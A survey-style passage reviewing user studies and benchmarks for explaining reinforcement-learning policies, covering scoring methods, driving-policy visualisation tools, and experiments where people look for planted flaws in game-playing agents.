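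A participant's confidence is *well calibrated* if it matches her accuracy. For example, when she says she is 80% sure, she is right about 80% of the time. One way to score this is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If she gives a 90% chance of a crash, she scores 0.01 when the car crashes and 0.81 when it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

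Many studies use verbal confidence scales instead, which only let researchers check whether accuracy rises with confidence. It doesn't always. With one explanation that Towers and colleagues tested, people were right on 21% of the answers they were "very confident" about, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

When the ground truth comes from human raters, researchers have to show that the raters agree more often than they would by luck. Cohen's kappa measures this as

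κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Two members of Baer's team sorted 200 written answers into three categories and agreed on 86.5% of them. Since most answers fell into one category, they would have agreed on about 47% by chance, which gives a kappa of 0.745.

Raw agreement is especially misleading when faults are rare. If two raters each call 95% of policies sound at random, they will agree about 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0. A high kappa doesn't prove that the raters are right, because they may share a mistaken belief.

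### Objective and subjective measures

*Objective measures* score what participants do, for example by counting the failures they find. *Subjective measures* are participants' own ratings, often on a scale from 1 to 5, of things like their trust in a policy or their understanding of it. According to *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, researchers examine understanding most often, and they commonly measure it by asking people how well they understand.

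Gyevnar and Towers argue that ratings alone can't show whether an explanation works. They record opinions, and the results may depend on how the researchers word a question and whom they ask. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to measure whether an explanation changes what people can do. For *debugging*, by which they mean checking a policy before use or investigating a fault afterwards, they propose five measures:

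| Measure | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next-action prediction | Predicts the policy's next action or actions | Can be easy to guess, and explains little about long runs |
| Goal prediction | Picks the policy's overall goal from a list | Requires several reward functions and a trained policy for each |
| Sub-goal prediction | Predicts what the policy will try to achieve next | Has no agreed definition of a sub-goal |
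| Counterfactual prediction | Identifies a change to the state that would change the action | Takes heavy computation to verify the smallest change |
| Time taken | Answers while a hidden clock runs | Very noisy |

The measures also restrict which explanations researchers can test. An explanation that the car is about to brake gives away the answer to a question about its next action, and a counterfactual state does the same for a counterfactual question.

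A more basic limitation for assessing safety is that none of the five measures requires participants to judge whether a policy's behaviour is acceptable. The first four test whether participants know what the policy does, and the fifth measures how quickly they answer. A participant could therefore score perfectly on all five and still approve the car with the bad corner.

Gyevnar and Towers would keep ratings. Ratings record which tools people prefer and would probably adopt, and questions about mental effort give some idea of the workload. An engineer may stop using a tool that exhausts her even if it improves her d′. Researchers also need both ratings and performance measures to detect overconfidence, which is a gap between what people believe they understand and what they can do.

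### When ratings and substitute tasks mislead

A *proxy task* is a simplified task that stands in for the real one. Buçinca and colleagues ran an early test of whether results from proxy tasks carry over to realistic ones, using experiments on fat in food. In the proxy version, 183 people predicted what an AI would decide about a meal. In the realistic version, 102 other people made the decision themselves, most of them with the AI's advice. The explanations either showed four photographs of meals that the AI classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

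In the proxy task, 62% of participants preferred the AI that showed photographs. In the realistic task, 63% of those who saw both forms preferred the AI that listed ingredients. But when the AI's advice was wrong, they gave the right answer 63% of the time with photographs and 48% with ingredients. A designer who followed their preferences would have chosen the form that led to more mistakes. The proxy task would not have shown this difference, because people predicted the AI's decisions equally well with both forms. Buçinca and colleagues repeated the two experiments and got the same main results.

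They attribute the difference to the proxy task forcing people to study the AI, whereas people making a decision can skim or ignore its explanation. A smaller study supports this. Eleven people did the realistic task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the photographs, as in the proxy task. Talking may have made them think harder, but eleven people, mostly graduate students, are too few to establish this.

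The argument applies less directly to policy inspection. An engineer who certifies a policy studies it as her job, so in this respect a prediction task is closer to her work than the meal decisions are. But predicting an action is still different from noticing that it is dangerous.

Later evidence against relying on ratings is stronger. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) tested explanations of how to best use Social Security and found that satisfaction correlated only weakly with test results. People were satisfied even with placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but no useful content. Baer and colleagues found that ratings tracked how accurately people understood the rule among those who saw exact highlighting, but not among those who saw off-target highlighting. Assessors usually can't check whether an explanation is correct, so their sense of having understood is least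 informative when the explanation is wrong.

Objective measures can also give conflicting results. In the same experiment, some participants predicted the AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong rule when asked how it made them. If researchers had measured only prediction, they would have concluded that these participants understood the rule, when they either could not put it into words or did not know it.

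### Replacing participants with a coding agent

Rachum and colleagues propose EvalXRL, a benchmark without human participants. It would ask a coding agent, a language model that can read and run programs, to repair a broken policy. The agent would receive one explanation method, such as saliency maps or HIGHLIGHTS clips, and could use it as often as its budget allowed. As of August 2026, EvalXRL was a design with no results.

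The researchers would introduce each fault by changing the training program or the simulated environment. In one planned example, a policy collects treasure on a small grid, but its discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99. A treasure worth 10 that is five steps away is then discounted to 10 × 0.3^5, or about 0.02, while a treasure worth 1 that is one step away is discounted to 0.3. The policy therefore collects small nearby treasures instead of larger distant ones. Other planned faults include a temperature sensor that reads five degrees too high and a traffic-light policy trained on quiet roads but used at rush hour.

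The score is the share of the lost performance that the repair restores:

(repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

with values below 0 counted as 0 and values above 1 as 1. If the broken policy earns 40 points, a healthy one 90 and the repaired one 70, the score is 0.6. A coding agent without any explanation method might reach 0.5 on the same fault, and the method would then get credit only for the extra 0.1. At the other extreme, an agent that receives a plain description of the fault shows roughly how much a perfect diagnosis would help. Rachum and colleagues expect at least one method to make repairs worse, by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They would use unclipped scores to test this, since the clipped version can't distinguish harm from no effect.

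The main argument for replacing human participants with coding agents is cost. Rachum and colleagues estimate that agents are orders of magnitude cheaper and faster, and they plan at least six runs for each pairing of fault and method. Few user studies could compare so many methods on the same faults. The score also depends on how well the repaired policy performs, so an explanation doesn't score higher for being pleasant to read. Engineers also increasingly give debugging work to coding agents, so it is useful to know what helps the agents.

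The main objection is that a language model doesn't read as a person does. Rachum and colleagues acknowledge that a method may help the agent without helping people. They think a method is unlikely to help people without helping the agent, because the agent is a fairly literal reader, but this is doubtful for videos and maps, which researchers designed for people to look at. A language model may also find a fault without relying on the explanation, by recognising similar bugs from its training data or by reading the source code. Comparison with the no-explanation runs should reveal some of these cases. Rachum and colleagues suggest interviewing about 12 people with programming experience to see whether their verdicts match the agent's, and they regard the benchmark as a filter until someone has done those interviews.

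The design is also limited as a measure of human judgement because every policy in it is broken and the coding agent has this information from the start. The score therefore doesn't account for false alarms, and it can't show whether an assessor who didn't know about the fault would have approved the policy.

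## Experiments with maps of policy behaviour in driving tasks

Research groups in Saarbrücken and Dresden have built several tools that draw a driving policy's behaviour on a map of the track, and they tested how well people read such maps in two user studies. In the first, 20 people who knew machine learning inspected policies for a single car. In the second, 68 students looked for crashes and near-crashes in traffic, half with the new tool and half with a plainer one. Timo Gros of Saarbrücken and David Groß of Dresden worked on both studies, which are called Groß's study (the first) and Gros's study (the second) here.

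### Crash risk as a computed result

The groups' earlier tools rely on statistical model checking, which uses many simulated runs to estimate how often a policy crashes. *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) describes a version for neural networks. A program passes the car's state to the network, receives an action and randomly determines whether the action works. On the paper's slippery road, actions failed 20% of the time, leaving the car's velocity unchanged. The program repeats these steps until the car crashes, reaches the goal or has made 10,000 moves. The share of runs from a given starting state that end in a crash is the estimated crash probability for that state.

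The researchers required each estimate to have a 95% chance of lying within 0.01 of the true value. By the usual approximation, that takes about 9,600 runs from a state where the car crashes half the time, but only about 400 from one where it crashes 1% of the time. This fits their finding that half-trained policies took the longest to check, since badly trained ones consistently crash and well-trained ones consistently arrive. A margin of 0.01 is too wide to distinguish a crash risk of 1 in 200 from 1 in 2,000, and a tighter margin runs into the limits of sampling described earlier.

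The program can handle large state spaces because it never has to store the whole space. When the researchers enlarged a track to almost 150 million states, the number of runs needed per starting cell barely rose. But the larger track had many more starting cells, and the full set of scaling experiments took 158,377 processing hours, or about 18 years if run sequentially on one machine.

Heat maps present the results to a human analyst. The colour of each cell gives the probability of crashing, or of reaching the goal, for a car that starts there at rest. Reaching the goal is the stricter test, because a car that stays parked avoids crashing but never reaches the goal. For each of three tracks, the maps show results for the network that had earned the most reward. The crash probability was below 0.1 on most of the smallest track, but above 0.5 on sizeable parts of the other two.

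The maps also showed damage that could not be seen from the training score. Between 70,000 and 90,000 practice drives on one track, a policy's average reward rose slightly. Its chance of reaching the goal also improved overall, but fell below 25% in an area near the start. An engineer who chose the policy with the highest score would have chosen the one with this weak area. On a ring-shaped track, another policy had begun all its practice drives at the starting line and happened to find the goal by the lower route first. It then ignored the upper part of the ring, a problem that was obvious on the map but could not be detected from the score.

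These heat maps cover only cars that start from rest, so the analyst can't tell from a cell's colour what happens to a car that arrives there at speed. TraceVis, a three-dimensional viewer from the same groups, lets the user choose the starting velocity. According to the project's web page, Perspicuous Computing's *TraceVis*, the viewer draws each cell as a block whose colour and height show the crash probability, and further blocks along the walls mark where the crashes happen. The user can also open the individual runs from one start, which the software groups by outcome, with crashes in orange and red and successful drives in blue.

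Baier, Christakis and colleagues (2020) add in *Lab Conditions for Research on Explainable Automated Decisions* that the viewer helps an analyst tell whether a crash came mainly from a bad decision or mainly from the slippery road. With TraceVis, the computer measures the danger before anyone looks. The analyst has to explain it, decide whether it is acceptable and choose where the policy needs more training.

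### Three glyphs for one state

Groß and colleagues instead drew the Q-values themselves. They wanted an engineer to be able to see how the policy ranks its nine possible actions in each state, across large parts of the state space at once. They designed three *glyphs*, small symbols whose shape and colour represent data.

The simplest, called *Chosen Action*, is a flattened raindrop whose tip points in the direction of the acceleration the policy chooses. Colour also shows the direction, so regions of similar decisions stand out even when the drops are tiny. If the policy keeps the current velocity, the drop becomes a black disc.

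*Directional Aggregation* uses the same drop to summarise all nine Q-values. The software first divides each Q-value by 100 and cuts off anything outside the range from −1 to 1. Call the result ω. It then multiplies each action's acceleration vector a by its ω and averages the products:

d = (1/9) Σ ωᵢ aᵢ

The drop points along d and gets longer as d does. For the car near the wall, the Q-value was −80 for accelerating and 60 for braking. A negative weight on a forward move and a positive weight on a backward move both push the drop backwards, so it points clearly towards braking.

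The average loses some information that matters for safety. When every action has the same Q-value, the nine acceleration vectors cancel out, so d is zero and the glyph is a black disc whether that value is 90 or −90. A state where the network predicts a good outcome for every action therefore looks the same as one where it predicts a crash for every action.

The third design, the *Q-Glyph*, avoids this by showing all nine values. A ring in the centre stands for keeping the velocity, and eight spikes for the eight directions of acceleration. A spike points outwards if its Q-value is positive and inwards if it is negative. Colour also shows the value, and a grid pattern marks the action with the highest value. Near the wall, the engineer would see a long inward spike for accelerating, a long outward spike for braking and a thin ring for keeping the velocity.

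The cut-off at −100 and 100 hides the extreme estimates, below −1,500, that some of the networks produced. Users can switch to the full range, but ordinary differences then become hard to see. If the largest value is 1,500, for example, a Q-value of 60 gets only 4% of the available length.

The tool stacks the glyphs of different policies above the same cell, one layer per policy, so that an engineer can compare them. Groß and colleagues suggest comparing successive stages of one training run, or policies trained with different discount factors or random seeds. On the largest map, the software computed the Q-values of ten policies in all 73,326 states in 3.2 seconds. The article reports this as 733,000 states, counting each state once per policy. Groß and colleagues don't expect anyone to look at all the states.

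Like HIGHLIGHTS, all three glyphs depend on the network's own estimates, so they can make a dangerous choice look sound. An engineer who finds the choice odd can click on the glyph to run the policy from that state and see the trace. But she has to suspect the state first, whereas a map of crash probabilities would already colour it as dangerous.

### What 20 technically trained people found

The participants received a manual and spent one to two hours with the tool.

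In the first part, participants looked for regions where a single policy was weak or dangerous. They answered multiple-choice questions and got 84% right. In the second part, they compared policies. Given candidate regions where further training might have made a policy worse, they identified 80% correctly. When they had to name such regions themselves, 95% of their answers were correct.

Participants probably scored higher on the apparently harder task because they could search freely, report the most obvious example and skip doubtful ones, whereas in the other task they had to judge every candidate they were given. The 95% therefore measures how often a reported region was really worse. It isn't a hit rate, because the article doesn't report how many worse regions participants missed, and those missed regions would worry someone certifying a policy.

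Participants also chose the best discount factor from nine options. According to the article, 43% chose 0.95 and 38% chose 0.99. Groß and colleagues regard both choices as good, because 0.95 gave the shortest routes and 0.99 gave policies that got stuck less often. The combined 81% is well above the 22% expected from guessing. However, the reported percentages are impossible if 20 people each gave one answer, since each person would count for 5%. Nine and eight answers out of 21 would fit, perhaps because someone named two values.

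In the final comparison, participants looked for places where policies trained with different random seeds differed in quality. Groß and colleagues report that all participants did this well, but they don't give a score.

These figures are hard to interpret because the study had no control group. An engineer given only ordinary traces, or plain arrows showing the chosen actions, might also have answered 84% of the questions correctly. The results of the first part are also hard to compare with chance because the article doesn't state how many options each question had. It refers readers to a supplement for the questions and doesn't explain how the researchers determined the correct answers.

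Participants could recognise, for example, a region where the policy was "undecided", meaning that several actions had similar Q-values. Anyone who understands a Q-Glyph can read this from the display, so a correct answer shows that the glyph is legible. To show that people can judge the policy, the researchers would have to mark the answers against something independent of the display, such as simulated crash rates. The choice of discount factor has a similar problem, because Groß and colleagues also settled on 0.95 and 0.99 as the best candidates in their own case study by looking at the same glyphs.

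Participants gave mostly favourable ratings, with the lowest for reading stacks. 55% preferred the Chosen Action glyph, which shows no Q-values, and 30%, mainly the more experienced, preferred the Q-Glyph. The article doesn't report accuracy for each glyph, so readers can't tell whether the most popular one also led to the best judgements.

The best evidence that the display is useful is the researchers' case study. They stacked a policy from the end of training on one from 70% of the way through and found several positions where the earlier policy set off towards the goal and the later one stood still. They concluded that the earlier policy was better. This fits the heat maps from another track, which had also shown that extra training made a policy worse. But the researchers had designed both the tool and the experiment, and they knew that extra training can have this effect.

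### From one car to traffic

Baier and colleagues called Racetrack a "toy example" and proposed to make it more realistic step by step. Gros and colleagues took one of those steps by adding other cars. These cars enter at the edges of the map, keep to the right, drive at a constant speed and turn at random at junctions. Parts of the road are icy, sandy or broken. A simple route planner chooses the streets, and the policy only has to avoid accidents on the way.

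Adding traffic makes a complete map of the state space impractical. If one other car can be in any of the 606 free cells of the largest Racetrack map, the number of states rises from 73,326 to about 44 million. A second car raises it to about 27 billion. Gros and colleagues therefore draw only states that occurred in a set of recorded traces, and pick out those near a collision.

They define these situations by *time to collision* (D), the smallest number of steps until the policy's car would hit another if both kept their present velocities. For example, if the car moves at two cells per step towards an oncoming car that moves at one cell per step, and the gap is six cells, the gap closes by three cells per step, so D is 2. A crash has D = 0. The tool displays situations with D from 0 to 3, which the researchers call "critical". Work on policy summaries also uses the term "critical states",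 but defines them by differences in Q-values.

Time to collision is a standard measure in research on automated driving. It doesn't depend on the network's own estimate of how well it will do, so near-collisions are flagged even when that estimate is far too high. However, the measure applies only to traffic. The tool adds collisions with walls at D = 0, so a car that repeatedly misses a wall by one cell gets no warning mark. The measure also assumes constant velocity, which can cause false alarms. For example, two cars approaching each other at a bend may be on a collision course if both go straight, even though each is about to turn.

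On the map, each cell with near-collisions has a circular glyph made of four rings. The centre stands for D = 0 and the outermost ring for D = 3, and the inner rings are larger so that the most urgent situations stand out. The colour of each ring shows the number of recorded situations. Because this is a count, not a rate, a cell with ten near-collisions in 1,000 crossings looks the same as one with ten in 20. An engineer who wants to know where the policy drives worst also needs the number of crossings.

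Clicking on a glyph opens a list of its situations. Users can filter the list by speed, amount of traffic, distance from the wall or outcome (for instance, only those with D = 1). From there they can open the *trace view*, which draws the car's path as circles joined by arrows, with the other cars' paths in grey. Near-collisions are red, and unusual states, such as a standstill or a slide on ice, are yellow. For the selected step, arrows show velocity and acceleration, and users can compare the car's intended position with its actual one.

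### The tool against plain traces

Gros and colleagues recruited 68 students through lectures and advertisements in the computer science building and paid them 20 euros each. Half used the full tool, and the other half used a baseline that showed the traces and marked random disturbances, such as a slide on ice, but lacked the map of near-collisions, the red marking and the arrows for velocity and acceleration. Everyone began with an untimed warm-up that explained near-collisions, and could refer to the explanation and two examples throughout.

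In the first part, participants had 20 minutes to sort seven given situations into seven classes. A class combines whether there was a near-collision with what happened next and why. For each question, the researchers tested whether the difference between the groups could be chance:

| Situation | p-value |
|---|---|
| Near-collision, accident caused by a random disturbance | 0.33 |
| Near-collision, avoidable accident | 0.63 |
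| Near-collision, unavoidable accident | 0.08 |
| Near-collision, no accident because of luck | 0.13 |
| Near-collision, no accident because the policy prevented it | 0.81 |
| No near-collision, accident caused by a random disturbance | 1.00 |
| No near-collision, avoidable accident | Not reported |

None of the differences was significant at the 95% level. Gros and colleagues acknowledge this in their results, although they claim in their introduction that the tool improved classification. They point out that the tool group did better on five of the six questions. If the tool made no difference and the questions were independent, that group would do at least this well about 11% of the time.

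The study could easily have missed a real effect. With 34 people per group and about half answering correctly, a difference on a single question would have to be around 30 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Comparing participants' total scores would have been more sensitive, but the paper gives no p-value for the overall result.

The paper names seven classes but charts only six, and doesn't explain why. The missing class is an avoidable accident with no near-collision before it, which matters because the tool shows no red warning in such a case. In the other class without a near-collision, the two groups did about equally well (p = 1.00). The labels may also have been hard to apply. In the one example situation the paper reproduces, the caption calls the accident unavoidable, while the main text assigns it to the class of accidents caused by a disturbance. That could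 be a numbering error, but the picture shows a car that can only move into positions where a crash is inevitable, and a student might well have wondered what put it there.

In the second part, a search task, participants had 30 minutes to find one example of each of the seven classes and explain why it belonged there. Two people whom the paper calls "expert users" marked the answers. The tool group gave about 15% more correct answers than the baseline group and accurately explained 90% of its correct answers. The paper describes the 90% as a 22% improvement, which puts the baseline group at about 74% if the improvement is relative, or 68% if it is in percentage points.

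The researchers report that the search results were significant at the 99% level. They classify the effect size as medium for correct answers and large for correct answers with a correct explanation, using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. They kept every participant in the analysis, even when an answer was odd, such as "the driver was asleep" as the explanation for one situation. Removing odd answers in various ways didn't change the findings.

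The p-values still call for some caution. They come from a chi-square test and Fisher's exact test, which assume independent observations, but each student could give up to seven answers. If the researchers pooled the answers, the p-values are too small, because a student who misunderstands the task is likely to get several wrong. The paper also doesn't report how often the two markers agreed, or whether they knew which group an answer came from. An explanation that mentioned the car's exact velocity might have revealed the group.

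### How far the search result goes

The tool group had a large advantage. Five of the seven classes require a near-collision, and the tool highlighted near-collisions in red, using the same definition as the scoring. The baseline group had to identify them by inferring the car's speed from the distance it covered in the previous step, then extending both cars' paths to see whether they met within three steps. Given this advantage, a gain of 15% is modest, and the lack of a clear gain in classification is surprising.

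Still, there is a good case for the design. Gros and colleagues built the tool to help people understand what a policy does in near-collisions, so it ought to mark them, and engineers who care about time to collision have no reason to calculate it by hand. Even with the red marking, participants had to work out whether an accident was avoidable, or whether the car escaped through skill or luck. The large effect for explanations suggests that the tool helped with some of this too.

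So the study gives reasonable evidence that people find and explain a known type of danger better when software computes it for them. The comparison can't show which feature helped, because the tool group had the map, the red marking, the velocities and the actions, and the baseline group had none of them. A third group with plain traces and velocity arrows would have shown how much of the difference came from the near-collision display and how much came from hiding the car's speed from the baseline group.

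The study also doesn't test whether the tool helps people notice dangers that its designers didn't define in advance. For example, a policy might creep along walls or hesitate at an empty junction until traffic arrives. Marking near-collisions could even make such faults harder to find, if users go straight to the red states and ignore the rest. Researchers could measure this by including both predefined and other faults, and comparing how often users find each kind.

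Computer science students can stand in for domain experts, the paper's intended users, when the task is to recognise a crash on a grid, but they are less suitable when the task is to certify a policy. Participants in the study didn't have to decide whether the policy was fit to drive. They knew that the recordings contained accidents and received a list of the types to look for. The Racetrack participants did judge the quality of policies, but the article doesn't report how often they called a sound policy dangerous.

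Gros and colleagues plan to combine the displays by adding crash probabilities and Q-values to the traffic tool. They also want to add tests of whether a failure was avoidable, which would automate another part of the work their students did by eye. Because crash probabilities and Q-values belong to individual states, the software would have to choose which of the many traffic situations on a stretch of road to show. In the longer term, they would like users to be able to draw a region on the map, set a rule for it such as a maximum speed, and have the policy retrained to follow that rule.

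## Experiments in which people look for a planted flaw

Participants in the traffic study looked for dangers that the researchers had defined beforehand, and the tool marked many of them in red. Other defects don't show up in a policy's score or ordinary behaviour, at least until conditions change. To test whether people can detect such defects, some researchers have trained a policy with a known flaw and asked people to compare it with a sound policy that performs about as well.

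### An agent that copied its moves

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, ran an early experiment of this kind with Breakout, a video game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. They added "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. The brightness of these pixels showed which move a strong expert agent would make next. They then trained an agent to imitate the expert from these frames. This agent could score well by reading the hints, a strategy that would be useless in a game without them. They trained a control agent the same way but with random hint pixels, so it had to learn from the game itself. After three million frames, both agents scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play.

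Thirty-one students at Oregon State University watched a video of each agent and said which had the more robust strategy. They then watched the same videos with saliency maps overlaid and answered again. The number who chose the control agent rose from 11 (35.5%) to 18 (58.1%), while the number who chose the copying agent fell from 15 to 8. Five people couldn't tell either time.

Everyone saw the plain videos first, and no group watched them twice without maps. Some of the change could therefore come from seeing the videos again, or from students thinking that a repeated question called for a new answer. The maps are the more likely cause, because students who switched generally said that one agent attended mainly to "the green dots". The final result is still modest, with 18 of the 26 students who made a choice getting it right. Random guessing would produce a result at least that good about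 4% of the time.

When shown the maps, 21 students named the hint pixels as the copying agent's main source of information. At least three of them did not choose the control agent as more robust. These students noticed the defect but apparently didn't see why it mattered. This is understandable, because an agent that reads perfect hints plays well as long as the hints are there.

The flaw also suited saliency maps, which highlight places on the screen, because the hint pixels sit in one fixed place. A map would help a viewer much less in spotting a policy that undervalues distant rewards, because that defect has no location on the screen.

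### Whether the maps themselves can be trusted

Saliency maps are easy to over-interpret, even for the people who make them. Greydanus and colleagues also trained an agent for Pong, a table-tennis game. It won over 95% of its games, often with a shot that the built-in opponent could not return. As the ball approached, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and almost nothing else. The researchers concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works against this predictable opponent. They may be right, but they blurred only one frame at a time, and the agent had a memory, so it could have been tracking the ball from earlier frames. Changing the ball's path and watching the agent's response would be a more direct test.

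Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, used counterfactual reasoning to test whether saliency maps explain what reinforcement learning agents do. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, report that Atrey and colleagues found the maps alone can lead people to wrong conclusions and advised against using them to explain behaviour. Olson and colleagues also cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and others, in which some saliency techniques gave the same results after the researchers randomised the network's parameters. Maps from those techniques therefore can't show a viewer what the network has learned.

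The Breakout result holds despite this criticism, because Greydanus and colleagues knew that the hint pixels mattered and could confirm that the maps were right. But the figure of 18 out of 31 applies to people with a correct map, and someone assessing an unfamiliar policy doesn't have confirmation that the map is correct.

### An agent that couldn't see its own ship

Olson and colleagues instead tested counterfactual states, which their software generated from images of the game Space Invaders. In this game, the player moves a ship along the bottom of the screen, shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers.

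They needed several attempts to find a suitable flaw. When they hid half the screen from the agent, it played only in the visible half, so the flaw was obvious. When they hid the bullets, it spent most of the game under the barriers. Hiding the barriers made no difference because the agent learned where they were. When they hid the aliens, it never learned to play well. They finally hid the agent's own ship. After training for much longer than the sound agent, the flawed agent reached almost the same average score.

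The 60 participants were not machine-learning experts, and about half were undergraduates. They played the game for five minutes and watched each agent play one full game. The researchers told them that one agent had malfunctioning sensors, then asked which agent it was and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers.

Participants then studied 20 situations with explanations, ten from each agent's game. Each explanation showed the original image, a changed image in which the agent would have acted differently, and highlights of the differences. For every situation, participants ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. The software added up the ticks in a chart, and participants answered the original two questions again.

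Half the participants saw the generated images. The other half saw real frames. The software chose these from a library of 25 million by finding the closest match in which the agent had acted differently. The table shows how many people in each group of 30 picked out the flawed agent.

| Type of changed image | When asked | Right | Wrong | Can't tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | After the videos | 17 | 10 | 3 |
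| Generated | After the explanations | 27 | 2 | 1 |
| Real frame | After the videos | 19 | 9 | 2 |
| Real frame | After the explanations | 14 | 9 | 7 |

The paper reports a rise from 57% to 90% (17 to 27 people) in those who chose the right agent out of two, whether or not they identified the flaw. Nobody named the ship as the blind spot after the videos. After the explanations, 18 people (60%) did so in the group with generated images and five (17%) in the other group. Guessing both answers would succeed 12.5% of the time.

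Some of the paper's statistics are unreliable. It gives p-values of 0.0011 and 10⁻⁹ for what appears to be the same comparison, and one passage describes the group with real frames as significantly more successful after the explanations, although that group's accuracy fell. The main result still holds. For the rise from 17 to 27, a test suited to repeated answers from the same people gives a p-value of at most about 0.02, regardless of which people changed their answers. The group with real frames also had the videos, the chart and a second chance to answer, so these can't explain the difference between the groups.

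Olson and colleagues conclude that giving no explanation is better than giving a bad one. But the number of wrong answers in the second group stayed at nine while the number of people who couldn't tell rose from two to seven, so the real frames seem to have made people less sure rather than misled them. The frames often differed from the original in many ways at once, with whole groups of aliens added or removed. Some participants said they couldn't work out what the changes had to do with the agent's decision. Even so, all 60 participants described the explanations as useful.

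In every image generated for the flawed agent, the ship stayed where it was, because the agent's decisions didn't depend on the ship's position. This consistency could help participants spot the flaw. The researchers also used a stronger setting for this agent than for most others, to make the changes in its images easy to see. Some participants may have noticed a difference between the two sets of images that came partly from the setting. That would help them choose between the agents, but would probably help less with recognizing that the flaw involved the ship.

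After watching the videos, 36 of 60 people across both groups picked the flawed agent, slightly more than guessing would explain. None of those 36 named the ship, though about nine would have if they had chosen at random among the four objects. They seem to have settled on plausible but wrong explanations. One participant, for example, blamed the barriers because they had more damage on the ship's side than on the aliens' side.

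### Looking for the trigger of a fault

A single image can reveal that an agent is always blind. If a fault appears only in certain circumstances, people need to see the events that lead up to it, and what they see depends on how the clips were chosen. The HIGHLIGHTS rule favours states in which the best and worst actions have very different Q-values. In *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) set out to show an agent's limitations as well as its capabilities. Their method selects sequences of states by frequency, uncertainty, predictability and contradiction, according to Olson and colleagues.

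Rules of this kind can work well in one task and badly in another. *ACTER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) compared several by computer, including some partly based on Sequeira and Gervasio's ideas. For each failure, a rule picked an important earlier moment, and the program checked whether a different action at that moment would have prevented the failure. In a highway simulation, a different action would have prevented 53% of crashes when the rule picked moments of uncertainty and 15% when it picked moments of certainty. In a simulation where the agent had to keep a tomato plant alive, the corresponding figures were 0% and 90%. For HIGHLIGHTS, they were 23% on the highway and 92% with the tomato plant. An assessor who doesn't know why a policy fails has no good way to tell which rule will show her the cause.

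ASQ-IT lets viewers describe the clips they want to see. Amitai and colleagues tested it on a highway car that combined two policies. The first policy drove normally until the car was in the second lane and above another car on the screen. The second then took over and tried to hit other vehicles. Thirteen graduate students, who had all taken at least one course in AI or machine learning, looked for the trigger while thinking aloud in front of a researcher. Eight used ASQ-IT, and five watched clips from a list of 40 that a version of HIGHLIGHTS had selected.

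In a warm-up with a different fault, participants chose its trigger from four options. All eight ASQ-IT users found it, six of them as soon as they queried the right option. The HIGHLIGHTS users mostly based their answers on which option they had seen most often.

For the main task, the researchers showed participants two clips of the collision fault and explained that the car was trying to hit other cars. Participants listed possible triggers, checked them with their tool and gave a single final answer. A list that included the exact trigger earned two points. An exact final answer earned three points, and a partly right one earned one.

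The ASQ-IT group's average score rose from 1.0 to 1.88 points, while the HIGHLIGHTS group's fell from 2.0 to 1.4. By the end, four of the eight ASQ-IT users and one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users had identified the exact trigger. If the tools made no difference, there would be about a 32% chance of a split at least this favourable to ASQ-IT, so the final scores are weak evidence that it works better. The HIGHLIGHTS group also started ahead, which left it less room to improve.

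Four of the five HIGHLIGHTS users included the exact trigger in their first suggestions, but three of them later replaced it with a vaguer answer. HIGHLIGHTS users couldn't request clips to test an idea, and they complained that the selection favoured moments just before a crash and often left out what had caused it. One watched 108 videos, and their final answer was still only partly right. ASQ-IT users could include a suspected trigger in a query and see what followed. One started with a theory about the speed of the cars ahead, noticed a pattern after several queries and identified the exact trigger.

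### Agents under attack and altered surroundings

Researchers can also cause failures by attacking the agent. In the user study for *xSRL*, an agent had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles while an attacker forced harmful actions on it in states of high estimated risk. A protected version either handed control to a separate safety policy when the risk was too high or used another method of safe training. Each of the 270 participants received one of three kinds of explanation: the estimated reward and risk at selected steps, a graph of the whole policy that grouped similar states, or a combination of the two.

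Participants said what the agent would probably do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Explanation | Unprotected agent under attack | Protected agent under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Values at selected steps | 48% | 69% |
| Graph of the policy | 60% | 74% |
| Both | 60% | 77% |

People understood the unsafe agent less well with every type of explanation, by 13 to 21 percentage points. This matters because an assessor most needs to understand a policy when it is dangerous, but the gap may have little to do with the explanations. Participants had already watched videos in which the unsafe agent, which was unprotected, failed under attack and the protected one succeeded. Anyone who assumed that a protected agent avoids danger and arrives safely would have got many answers right. The graphs also predicted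 individual actions poorly, getting about a third of the protected agents' actions right and 43% of the unsafe agent's, so participants did better where the graph was less accurate.

Combining the explanations gave no advantage over the graph alone for the unsafe agent. It gave a small advantage for the safe agent, but the paper reports no significance test for it. The 74% is also uncertain, because a more detailed breakdown in the paper lists a score of 40% for one of the three groups behind that figure, which would bring the average down to about 65%. Because every group received some explanation, the study can't show whether any explanation was better than the videos alone.

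In the last task, participants chose which of two agents was safer. Between 70% and 90% of each group that saw the graph or the combined explanation chose the protected agent. Among groups that saw values at selected steps, the share ranged from 40% to 93%, depending on the method of protection. The graph and the combined explanation let people see whether the agent reached its goal, so choosing with them was closer to reading a result than to diagnosing a defect. Even so, nine of the 30 people in one of these groups chose the unprotected agent.

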